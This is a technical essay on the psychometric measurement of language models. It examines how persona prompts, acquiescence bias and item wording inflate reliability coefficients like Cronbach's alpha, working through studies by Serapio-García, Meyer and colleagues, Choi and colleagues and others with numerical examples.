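Serapio-García and colleagues reused the 1,250 profiles in every questionnaire to link a respondent's score on one test to its score on another. Reusing profiles can also produce high correlations between tests. Suppose the model also answers a second three-item extraversion scale under the eight prompts with biographies. The biographies affect answers to both scales in the same way, but the noise in one scale is unrelated to the noise in the other. Each of the nine pairs of items across the scales has a covariance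 of 1, so the totals have a covariance of 9. Each total has a variance of 12, so the correlation is 9/12 = 0.75. Without the biographies it would be zero. If the second scale measured anxiety, and the shy biography raised its answers by as much as the sociable one lowered them, the correlation would be −0.75.

Linking the two tests this way is legitimate, since psychologists also give both tests to the same people, but the correlation can have a different cause. When people who score high on one extraversion test also score high on another, a lasting trait is a plausible explanation, because nobody gave them a description to follow. The simulated respondents differed because the researchers wrote different biographies into their prompts. A correlation of 0.90 is therefore evidence that the model draws similar conclusions from a biography when answering two different questionnaires, a skill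 the untuned models lacked.

### The authors' defence

Serapio-García and colleagues call alpha necessary but not sufficient, so they set several requirements. Alpha, omega and the third coefficient all had to reach 0.70. Scores for the same trait on the two inventories had to correlate at 0.60 or more, and this correlation had to exceed those with other traits by at least 0.40 on average. The scores also had to relate to aggression, mood, values and creativity roughly as they do in people.

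The requirement about other traits is the most useful of these safeguards, because a biography that made all of a persona's answers more favourable would raise the correlations between different traits as well as between two measures of the same trait. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have passed on consistency alone, with alphas of 0.88 to 0.95 and a same-trait correlation of 0.84, but the average gap between its same-trait and different-trait correlations was only 0.28. Flan-PaLM 540B had a gap of 0.51, so a single favourable or unfavourable impression can't explain its results. The check can't rule out the influence of a biography that bears on one trait in particular, such as one with a line about being shy, which would raise the same-trait correlation for that trait and leave most of the others unchanged.

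The researchers had validated questionnaires mostly against other questionnaires, so they also tested generated text. For each of the five traits, they wrote prompts with adjectives at nine levels. For extraversion, these ran from "extremely" introverted, silent and timid to "extremely" extraverted, talkative and bold. They combined every level with the 50 biographies, making 2,250 prompts. The largest model from each of four families answered the IPIP-NEO under these prompts and also wrote social media posts, from which a separate program estimated personality. The questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

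This is better evidence than another questionnaire would be, because writing a post is quite different from picking a number. It shows that a personality description in the prompt affects both kinds of output, and that questionnaire scores reflect the description. A developer could therefore use the questionnaire to check whether a persona prompt has worked.

However, the comparison with people favors the models, because the prompts ranged from one extreme to the other. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest. Few groups of people vary that much, and a wider range raises correlations. If a group's spread on a trait doubled and nothing else changed, a correlation of 0.38 would become about 0.63. The design also can't show whether questionnaire scores would predict a model's writing when no prompt names the trait.

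The published abstract claims only that measurements are reliable and valid for some models "under specific prompting configurations". The claim sounds much larger without that condition, as when Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* announced the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots.

The authors report a further limit in an appendix. They decided against conventional factor analysis as a check on their results, partly because they were using existing tests with standard scoring. They also wrote that their personas were duplicated across prompts, so the variation was not random enough for the method. They ran an exploratory factor analysis anyway, with explicit caution. The concern likely extends to omega and alpha, which rest on the same variation. If the differences among the prompts are poorly suited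 to showing which items belong together, then a high alpha from those prompts is weak evidence that the items share a trait.

### Half the spread and a higher alpha

Newer models are just as consistent, sometimes too consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) compared 37 models released between late 2024 and mid-2026 with 263 Lithuanian employees. The employees had answered 68 items on attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. Each model answered as 100 of these employees, using a profile for each one that gave details such as gender, age, education, role and sector but none of the person's answers.

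The simulated employees differed from one another much less than the real ones. For the median model, the standard deviation of an item was 0.55 times the human value on the performance questionnaire and 0.47 times on the engagement questionnaire. But alpha was higher than the human value in 79 per cent of combinations of model and subscale, with a median difference of 0.05. A researcher who treats alpha as a mark of quality would conclude that the simulated data were better than the real data.

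Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the higher alphas to the narrower spread, arguing that less variable answers are automatically more consistent and leave less variance "to disagree on". This can't be the whole explanation. If every answer in the earlier example moves halfway towards its item's mean, the sum of the item variances falls from 6 to 1.5 and the variance of the total falls from 12 to 3, but alpha is still 3/2 × (1 − 1.5/3) = 0.75. The correlations don't change either, since a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the units.

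Alpha changes only if the prompt effect and the noise shrink by different proportions. In the example, P and N are both 1. Halving an item's standard deviation reduces its variance from 2 to 0.5, and alpha then depends on how that 0.5 divides up:

| Prompt effect (P) | Noise (N) | Alpha for three items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

A less varied group of people usually has a lower alpha, because the real differences between its members are smaller while the noise in their answers stays about the same. With P at 0.25 and N still at 1, alpha falls to 0.43. Higher alphas alongside a narrower spread therefore suggest that noise in the models' answers shrank by a larger proportion than shared variation did.

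Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit has some direct evidence that personas produce consistency. They had 31 models answer one item, "I don't like changes", 20 times for each of 30 employee profiles. When a model repeated the item for the same profile, its answers had an average standard deviation of 0.21. The standard deviation between profiles was 0.55, compared with 0.83 among the real employees. The variance between profiles was therefore about seven times the variance between repeats.

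Much of the variation in answers between profiles came from one line, the employee's rating of how personally relevant the recent changes at work were. The models' answers correlated with this rating at −0.72 on average, so simulated employees who found the changes irrelevant appeared to dislike change. In the human sample, the correlation was only −0.14. The simulated answers had almost no correlation with the same employees' real answers (0.05 on average).

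If that line also moved the other items about attitudes to change, it would act like the biography in the example and raise alpha for the whole scale. This is an inference, because the audit traces only this one item. The pattern also appears when answers vary widely. Gemini 3 Flash varied more than the real employees on this item, with a standard deviation of 0.95, and its answers followed the relevance rating even more closely, at −0.94.

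The format may also have contributed, because in the main comparison each model gave all 68 answers in one reply, so earlier answers could influence later ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė offer this as a hypothesis, along with the idea that a model turns a detailed profile into one general impression. Both remain hypotheses because they calculated the relevant statistics only for questionnaires that a model completed in a single reply. Recalculating alpha from answers given in separate requests would show how much of the excess comes from the shared reply.

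Asking six models to use the full scale and to answer with the natural variability of a real person raised the standard deviation across the items of a single questionnaire from 0.82 to 0.99, closer to the human 1.19. However, the similarity between the models' item correlations and the human pattern fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.66. This is only a partial test, because it measures spread within a questionnaire and not between respondents. The result is still consistent with the fact that spread and correlation are separate properties, so a prompt can make the spread more human without doing the same for the correlations.

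The audit handles alpha more sensibly than most studies do. It scores each model by how far its alpha is from the human value, so an alpha that is too high counts against the model. On the attitudes scale, the models' alphas differed from the human value by between 0.02 and 0.08. A simple statistical program came within about 0.01 because it drew random answers with correlations copied from the human data. It had no persona and no information about what the items meant.

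## Response bias and inflated reliability

Answers to a scale's items can also correlate because of response bias, where a respondent favours one end of the answer range, or one labelled option, regardless of the statement. A bias towards agreeing is called acquiescence. If some respondents lean towards 4 and 5 and others towards 1 and 2, their answers to any set of forward-keyed items will correlate, even if the items have nothing in common. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* explains that acquiescence makes positive correlations between items more positive and negative ones less negative.

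Forward-keyed items alone cannot distinguish a trait from a habit of agreeing. A respondent who answers 4 to "is outgoing, sociable" may be sociable or may answer 4 to most items. On the reverse-keyed item "tends to be quiet", a sociable respondent answers 2, while a habitual agreer answers 4 again.

Bias raises alpha only if respondents differ in it, since a shift that they all share leaves the correlations between items unchanged.

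### The trait-and-bias model

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put this reasoning into an equation:

answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + e

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, and θ is the respondent's trait level on the same scale. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias, b, is positive for a respondent who leans towards the high end and negative for one who leans towards the low end. The noise, e, is specific to one respondent's answer to one item.

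Suppose a model has a trait level of 3.3 and a bias of 0.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without noise, it would answer a forward-keyed item with 3 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 4.2 and a reverse-keyed item with 3 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6. Reverse keying changes the sign of the trait's 0.3 deviation from the midpoint but leaves the bias unchanged.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Let F be a respondent's mean answer to the forward-keyed items and R the mean raw answer, before recoding, to the reverse-keyed ones:

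F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. This gives an estimate of each:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

For the model above, the half-difference gives 3 + 0.6/2 = 3.3 and the half-sum gives 7.8/2 − 3 = 0.9.

The equations also show whether trait or bias accounts for more of the differences among respondents. A higher trait level raises F and lowers R, while a higher bias raises both. The covariance of the two means across respondents is therefore

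covariance of F and R = variance of b − variance of θ

The correlation between F and R is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F then have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. This holds even when trait and bias are correlated, because the terms that their correlation adds cancel out.

If trait and bias are independent and noise is negligible, F and R both have a variance equal to the sum of the trait and bias variances. Their correlation is then

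ρ = (variance of b − variance of θ) / (variance of b + variance of θ)

and solving for the part that bias contributes gives

bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation ρ of −1 means respondents differ only in the trait, 0 means trait and bias contribute equally, and +1 means respondents differ only in bias. Noise pulls ρ towards 0 and the share towards one half, so the difference between two groups looks smaller than it is.

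In this model, "trait" means anything that pushes answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions. That includes social desirability, so balanced keying does not remove it. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* that reversing the items reduced this effect in GPT-4 by only about half.

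### Ten items, with and without reversal

Suppose respondents have a trait variance of 0.1, a bias variance of 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.6 for each item. A scale has ten items, all forward-keyed. Each item has a variance of 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.6, and each pair of items shares both the trait and the bias, so its covariance is 1.0. With 45 pairs, the total score has a variance of 10 × 1.6 + 2 × 45 × 1.0 = 106, and

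alpha = 10/9 × (1 − 16/106) = 0.94

The trait contributes 10² × 0.1 = 10 of those 106 units, or 9 per cent. Bias contributes 90 units and noise 6.

If five of the items are reversed and recoded as usual, the recoding restores the direction of the trait but reverses the direction of the bias. Two items with the same keying still have a covariance of 1.0, while two with opposite keying have a covariance of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. There are 20 pairs with the same keying and 25 with opposite keying, so the covariances sum to 20 × 1.0 − 25 × 0.8 = 0. The variance of the total is therefore 16, the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0.

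The numbers of reversed items in between give intermediate results:

| Reversed items out of ten | Alpha | Trait's share of the score variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.87 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 63% |

Alpha falls as the score gets better. On the balanced scale, bias cancels out of the total and most of what remains reflects the trait, but the negative covariances between opposite-keyed items lower alpha. Dropping the reverse-keyed items would raise alpha but produce the worst score in the table.

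Two reversed items in ten, as on the old BFI openness scale, are also too few to reveal response bias. Alpha is still 0.74, above the usual minimum, even though bias and noise make up four fifths of the score variance.

### Fifty-six models and two batteries

Meyer and colleagues applied the model to 56 instruction-tuned language models, 46 with public weights and ten proprietary. Each language model counted as one respondent, had no persona, and answered each item in a fresh context. The researchers compared the language models with two human samples. One was 20,993 people who had taken the 300-item IPIP-NEO, where 40 to 60 per cent of each trait's items are reverse-keyed. The other was 1,507 people who had completed a set of questionnaires and tasks about taking risks.

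On the IPIP-NEO, the correlation between the forward and reverse means had opposite signs in people and models for all five traits:

| Trait | People | All 56 models | Without five constant responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

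People who agreed with "I worry about things" tended to disagree with "I keep my cool", whereas models that gave high ratings to one kind of statement tended to give high ratings to the other. By the formula above, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number for every item lowers the models' shares only to between 78 and 87 per cent.

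Trait variance can be small even if models respond to the content of the statements. If all 56 models were equally and strongly agreeable, they would differ only in bias, and the bias share would be 100 per cent. However, most models' estimated trait levels were close to the midpoint on every trait, which is evidence against this explanation.

The researchers then examined internal consistency across 29 instruments, five from the IPIP-NEO and 24 from the risk battery. Each instrument is a scale or task that measures one trait or facet. Tasks can be keyed too. In a choice between two lotteries, the riskier one can be option A in some problems and option B in others, so a model that prefers risk will choose differently from one that prefers the letter B.

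The models' items correlated less with each other on instruments with more reverse-keyed items. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the mean inter-item correlation was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' items correlated at 0.61 on average, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. (The corresponding correlation in the ten-item example is 1.0/1.6, or 0.63.) On balanced instruments, the models' mean correlation was near zero, and alpha fell to −0.52 on one task. People were less consistent than the models on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items and more consistent on balanced ones.

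Many of the 29 instruments are facets of the same questionnaire, so they are not independent, and one-sided and balanced scales may differ in subject as well as keying. The exact value of −0.95 therefore deserves less weight than the reversal of sign on the IPIP-NEO, where the comparison is within one trait and one questionnaire.

### Negation, size and prompting

Language models handle the word "not" unreliably, and reverse-keyed items often contain it. A model that overlooked "not" would agree with a statement and its opposite even if it had no bias towards agreement. Meyer and colleagues therefore recalculated the IPIP-NEO correlations using only reverse-keyed items without negation. They changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, so misread negations can't explain the result.

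The researchers also tried ten prompting conditions, which varied whether the prompt included earlier items, whether answers were taken from generated text or token probabilities, and whether the answer options ran in the usual or reverse order. Some conditions gave each model the recorded answers of the 1,507 human participants as if they were its own earlier answers. The correlation between keying and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. In every condition, it differed by at most 0.09 between models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

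Among the open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were slightly less biased, but the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' bias was about the same as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion.

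Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average human respondent and find that even the proprietary models are consistently more biased. This benchmark is too strict because the average shows less bias than most individuals do. Averaging thousands of people's answers removes noise and also cancels yes-saying against no-saying.

### Profiles that depend on the items

If bias is large, a model's profile changes with the choice of items. The model with a trait level of 3.3 and a bias of 0.9 scores 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items alone. Its raw mean of 3.6 on the reverse-keyed items becomes 2.4 after recoding. A researcher could describe the same model as markedly extraverted using the forward-keyed items or as mildly introverted using the reverse-keyed ones.

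Meyer and colleagues computed both kinds of profile on the 14 instruments that allowed it. The average absolute bias was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones, and individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. The bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30). One of the risk tasks is hard to interpret because its forward- and reverse-keyed problems also differ in whether the gambles involve gains or losses, so a respondent who treats the two differently would look biased.

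The study's title says that apparent profiles are largely an artifact, and the evidence for this is strong for one-sided scales. For long balanced scales, the claim goes further than the statistical model supports, because the bias share describes differences among respondents before bias cancels between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. With the variances from the ten-item example, a 60-item scale with half its items reversed has an alpha of 0.77, and the trait accounts for 91 per cent of the variance in the total score. With the actual neuroticism scale's 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, the figure is 84 per cent. The full IPIP-NEO score may therefore be a fair measure of the small differences that language models show in response to content, though this does not establish what those differences mean.

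*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides an independent check on more recent systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the 25 models answered the 44-item BFI 30 times at a temperature of 1, and Contreras used each model's average answer. For extraversion, alpha was 0.93 on the forward-keyed items alone and 0.17 on the full scale. The trait-and-bias model predicts this pattern, and because the answers were sampled randomly, the pattern does not depend on always taking a language model's most probable answer.

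The other four traits had alphas between 0.63 and 0.80. A bias as dominant as the one in the example would not produce alphas that high on every scale. Openness, at 0.78, is weak evidence against such a bias because only two of its ten items are reversed. Conscientiousness is stronger evidence because four of its nine items are reversed. The variances in the example would give it an alpha of 0, but the observed alpha was 0.72, so on that scale, at least, the models' answers depended substantially on the items' content.

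Contreras also wrote a new questionnaire about the habits of language models, such as adding disclaimers, and its five scales had alphas of 0.93 or more. About half of the original items were reverse-keyed, and on the final scales the gap between forward and reverse items was at most 0.22 points, which suggests little bias. But Contreras kept only items that loaded strongly on a factor, and set each item's direction by the sign of its loading. If a habit of agreeing had made a recoded item load in the wrong direction, this step would have reversed the recoding and made the item consistent with its scale again. Two of the scales kept so few negative-loading items that Contreras advises treating them as forward-only.

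### Yes-sayers and no-sayers

People usually show a bias towards agreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the same tendency, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, on 7,595 binary questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version asked the model to choose between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed.

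In English, replacing the two labels with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers rejecting the proposition by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and concludes that models answering in English are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

The English counts fit a tendency to disagree better than a preference for the word "no". When the question is "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", answering "no" means that the clause is valid. A consistent model would therefore say "no" as often as it had chosen "Valid" or its equivalent in the neutral version. GPT-4o had chosen that label 2,129 times but said "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models also fell short. All five therefore moved towards rejecting the proposition under this wording too. Braun compares the 1,476 with the 1,265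 times that GPT-4o had chosen the opposite label, which makes it look like an increase.

The neutral version is also an imperfect baseline because the label equivalent to "yes" always came first, so a preference for the first option could have produced some of the change. Braun used only legal texts and one prompt for each version, and judging a contract is quite different from rating one's own sociability.

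Questions with known answers let researchers measure response bias without a neutral baseline. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether one statement follows from another, for instance whether someone who "must be at the party" is probably there. They measured bias as a model's accuracy when "yes" was correct minus its accuracy when "no" was correct. Bias ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model, which favoured "no", to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen3 model, which favoured "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25. The researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could, so the results describe immediate answers, as most questionnaire results do.

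Meyer and colleagues also found that some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement. They argue that this makes sycophancy, a trained tendency to please the user, an unlikely cause, since it should push every model towards agreement. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because sycophancy could still contribute to the bias of models that lean towards agreement. Each model's bias was fairly stable across similar instruments but less so between questionnaires and tasks. The cause remains unknown. The study included no base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, so it can't show whether the bias existed before that training.

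### How far the finding extends

Each model answered in its default state, so the bias shares don't apply to studies that use personas. A persona prompt adds differences that follow the content of the items, and these count as trait variance in the statistical model. Serapio-García and colleagues obtained alphas of 0.95 to 0.98 from Flan-PaLM 540B. The biographies in their prompts explain these values much better than response bias does, because they used the nearly balanced IPIP-NEO, where response bias lowers alpha. However, a strong bias would produce an alpha like the −0.63 they found for one trait in the untuned Llama 2.

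Meyer and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so each model gave its most probable answer and the noise term contains no random sampling. The noise term consists of reactions to particular items, and a single deterministic run can't show which of them are stable. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) studied such reactions by having ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing or how moral each word is, with five random samples per rating. They divided the variation into agreement about the word, each model's overall offset, each model's reactions to particular words, and noise. Models' reactions to particular words made up 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34.0 per cent for its association with gender.

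Models may therefore have stable individual differences that cancel out when questionnaire items are summed. However, rating a word is different from being disposed to act, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict anything else a model does.

Meyer and colleagues' evidence also covers only personality and risk. They queried the ten proprietary models only under the standard prompting condition, in April and May 2026. Ten models are too few to estimate a bias share for proprietary models as a group. The proprietary models' correlations between forward and reverse means were weaker than the open models' but still positive, unlike people's.

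### Balanced keying and reversed labels

Balanced keying is the established remedy for acquiescence. On balanced scales such as those of the BFI-2, this bias cancels out of a respondent's score but still affects the individual answers. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* reports that an adequate model of those answers needed an additional factor for acquiescence. Researchers who factor-analyze language models' answers have the same reason to include one.

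The bias cancels exactly only if it affects forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equally. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls this assumption improbable for people, partly because reverse-keyed items often contain negation. It is doubtful for models as well. Hasan and colleagues asked models the same logical questions in two negative forms, and the models were right 52 per cent of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" but only 34 per cent when it used "not correct" or "not valid". A reversed extraversion item should therefore be worded "tends to be quiet" rather than "is not outgoing".

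*CORE-OM as a routine outcome measure for adolescents with emotional disorders* found that a few positive items in a mostly negative questionnaire seemed to confuse human respondents and made the scales less reliable. For language models, though, alpha may fall after reversed items are added simply because the scale loses the consistency that response bias had supplied. Reporting the forward and reverse means separately, along with alpha, would show which has happened.

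A statistical correction does not reliably remove response bias. Such a correction fits a model that gives each respondent a constant shift, like b in the equation, and estimates the trait separately. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* systematically evaluated this approach and found that it did not help recover trait scores free of the bias. The correction is even harder on a questionnaire without reversed items, such as the PVQ, because trait and bias affect every item in the same way.

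Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier alternative, which nobody has yet tested. The statements stay the same, but the answer labels are reversed on half of them, so that 1 means "Agree" and 5 means "Disagree". A preference for high numbers would then raise agreement on some items and lower it on others, and so cancel out of the total. Reversing the labels on every item did not help in their own prompting checks, because the bias still affected all items alike.

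This would work only for a preference attached to a number or a position. A model that looks for the word "Agree" will find it at either end of the scale, and its bias will survive. Varying both the keying and the labels would separate the two habits. Let t be the trait's deviation from the midpoint, a the pull of the word "Agree", and p the pull of high numbers. After converting the answers so that a high value always means agreement, the mean deviations from the midpoint are:

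| | Usual labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items | t + a + p | t + a − p |
| Reverse-keyed items | −t + a + p | −t + a − p |

Half the difference between the columns gives p, half the difference between the rows gives t, and the average of all four cells gives a.

Two studies have used a related method, in which the model answers the same questions under both label orders. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the scale for a random half of the samples from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. After conversion to the original direction, the means for the two orders differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so position can have a large effect. Keeping both halves cancels this effect within each question. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also ran both orders, keeping the numbers in place and reversing their labels. Asking every item both ways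 doubles the number of requests, but reversing the labels on only half the items would require the two halves of the scale to be equally prone to bias.

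## Items whose wording reveals what they measure

The wording of a questionnaire item usually makes it easy to tell which construct the item measures. "Has a forgiving nature" and "is helpful and unselfish with others" plainly concern agreeableness, and so does the reverse-keyed "starts quarrels with others". A model that has learned that an assistant should be kind can agree with the first two and reject the third. Its score will be consistent even on a balanced scale, but the model may not be kind when a user asks for help with a quarrel. Balanced keying and reversed labels can cancel a habit of agreeing or of choosing high numbers, but they don't correct for answers chosen to fit the construct.

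### Predicting human answers from wording

*Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) raised a similar worry about people. It proposed a semantic theory of survey response, which holds that correlations between survey items largely follow from what the items mean. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will say the same of "Tomorrow is Tuesday". Most items are less closely related in meaning, but a person who says they like working somewhere will probably also deny wanting to quit.

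To test the theory, they used computer programs to estimate how similar in meaning each pair of items was, based on either patterns of word use in news and business texts or a database of word meanings. In three Norwegian surveys about leadership, motivation and work, these estimates explained 79, 53 and 47 per cent of the variance in the correlations between people's answers. They also calculated alpha using the similarity estimates in place of the real correlations. In the second survey, this gave an average alpha of 0.86 without using any answers, compared with 0.85 from the answers of 255 employees.

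Some of the paper's results are weaker than they look. The top figure in its headline range of 60 to 86 per cent comes from an analysis that also took into account which scales the items belonged to. That analysis was a regression with a separate term for each pair of scales, so it was bound to reproduce the average correlation between every two scales exactly, however the items were worded. The programs also could not distinguish a statement from its negation. For the first survey, the researchers used leadership theory to decide which similarities should count as negative, and this must account for part of the 79 per cent.

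The theory failed on a 60-item Big Five inventory taken by 5,332 business students, where similarity of wording explained only 0.4 per cent of the variance in the correlations. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this, because the writers of personality tests often choose items that are not near-synonyms. Newer language tools do better on values. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert (2025) used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to explain 55 per cent of the variance in how similar the dimensions of a revised PVQ are in human data. On three personality inventories, the method widened the range of the estimated correlations, but this does not show that they matched the human ones.

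The theory's supporters also limit their claims. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* (2020) explains that wording predicts how answers relate to one another, not how high they are. Respondents still decide for themselves how much they like their jobs, for example. A correlation that follows from wording can also reflect a real pattern among respondents, since people who like their jobs may really be less inclined to leave. *Measuring the menu, not the food* (2024) therefore suggests using similarity of wording as a baseline to test whether correlations between scales go beyond what the items' meanings would produce.

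The theory is harder to dismiss for language models, which learn from patterns of word use, as some of these programs did, and process meaning far better. If a simple similarity program can produce an alpha of 0.86 without respondents, the same value from a language model is weak evidence of a disposition.

### Questionnaires and everyday replies

Researchers have to look outside the questionnaire to test whether a disposition lies behind the answers. Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, used a benchmark called Value Portrait, which contains 104 real queries, some sent to chatbots and some to advice columns and forums, with five candidate replies to each. About 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and also completed short value and personality questionnaires. A reply was tagged with a value or trait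 if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with people's scores for that value or trait. In one query, somebody about to marry asks about etiquette because the fiancé's father is seriously ill. The reply that advises cancelling the wedding for now is tagged with conformity and conscientiousness.

In the first version of the study, ten models rated the replies the same way the people had. The 2026 revision, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, uses eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families and a measure closer to behaviour. Each model receives only the query, and the researchers calculate the probability that it would give each of the five replies. A model's benevolence score is the average log-probability of the replies tagged "benevolence".

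The researchers ranked each model's ten values and five traits by each method and correlated the rankings. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Comparison | Values | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| The same, with probabilities averaged per token | −0.04 | 0.17 |

Two questionnaires for the same constructs therefore agree well with each other, but neither says much about which replies a model is likely to give. (The short questionnaires agreed with the reply probabilities at 0.28 for values and 0.11 for traits.)

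The study also measured how far each model's answers to single items group by construct, using eta-squared:

eta-squared = variation between the construct averages / total variation among the item scores

Suppose a model scores 5, 4 and 3 on three benevolence items and 3, 2 and 1 on three power items. The overall mean is 3, and the squared distances from it add up to 10. If each score were replaced by its construct's average, 4 for benevolence and 2 for power, the squared distances would add up to 6. Eta-squared is 6/10 = 0.60, so the construct accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in the scores. Unlike alpha, eta-squared needs only one respondent and takes account of how high the answers are.

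Some grouping arises by chance. When labels are assigned to items at random, eta-squared averages (K − 1)/(N − 1) for K constructs and N items, or 0.20 in the example.

| Scores | Mean eta-squared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ, 40 items | 0.526 | 0.231 |
| BFI, 44 items | 0.492 | 0.093 |
| Reply probabilities, values | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Reply probabilities, traits | 0.018 | 0.029 |

Knowing which construct an item measures helps a great deal in predicting a model's answers on the questionnaires, but not at all with the everyday replies. A model that gives one benevolent reply a high probability is no more likely than chance to give the next one a high probability.

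These two findings are linked. A profile built by averaging unrelated replies is mostly noise, so it can't correlate strongly with anything. Its agreement with the questionnaires would be low even if they measured something real. Interpreting the low agreement therefore requires knowing whether Value Portrait can detect a construct when one is present.

There is some evidence that the benchmark can detect structure in values. Choi and colleagues replaced the models' probabilities with the average ratings of people whose data had not been used to assign the tags. Eta-squared for values was 0.084, against 0.023 expected by chance. For traits it was 0.032 against 0.018, which was not statistically significant, so the missing trait structure in the models' replies may be a fault of the benchmark. Even the value structure in the human ratings was much weaker than the structure models show on the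 PVQ, where eta-squared was 0.526.

About 170 of the 514 tags could be due to chance. With 46 raters, about 2 per cent of unrelated pairs would reach a correlation of 0.30 by chance, and the 520 replies and 15 constructs make 7,800 pairs.

Another objection is that the replies are fixed, so the model did not write them and might never do so. To see how plausible they were, the researchers sampled ten replies from each model for every query and ranked them with the five candidates by probability. Over all models, the best candidate had a median rank of fourth out of 15. For both Gemma models the median was eleventh, so all ten sampled replies were typically more probable than any candidate. The measure therefore compares replies that the Gemma models would rarely give.

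Long replies also score low whatever they express, because the probability of a whole reply falls with each extra token. Averaging per token reduces this penalty, and it changed the agreement on values from 0.31 to −0.04. The gap between the two methods remains under either scoring rule, but a profile that changes so much with the rule is a poor standard for judging a questionnaire.

In the first version of the study, the models' ratings of the replies gave a ranking of values that correlated at 0.61 on average with the ranking from the 40-item PVQ. For traits, the correlation with the BFI was only 0.26. That version used different models, so the 0.61 is only loosely comparable with the 0.31, but it suggests that part of the gap on values comes from switching between ratings and probabilities, and not from the questionnaire items alone. Universalism and benevolence ranked high by both methods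 in that version, which Choi and colleagues attribute to training on human preferences.

### Recognising the construct

Choi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the wording of questionnaire items, which reveals what they measure. They showed seven of the models items paired with definitions of constructs and asked whether each item measured the construct. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the correct matches and makes few false ones. Mean F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 across the four questionnaires but was 0.09 for the everyday replies. A program that compares the meanings of texts matched 77 to 81 per cent of questionnaire items to the right definition, but only 11 to 26 per cent of the replies.

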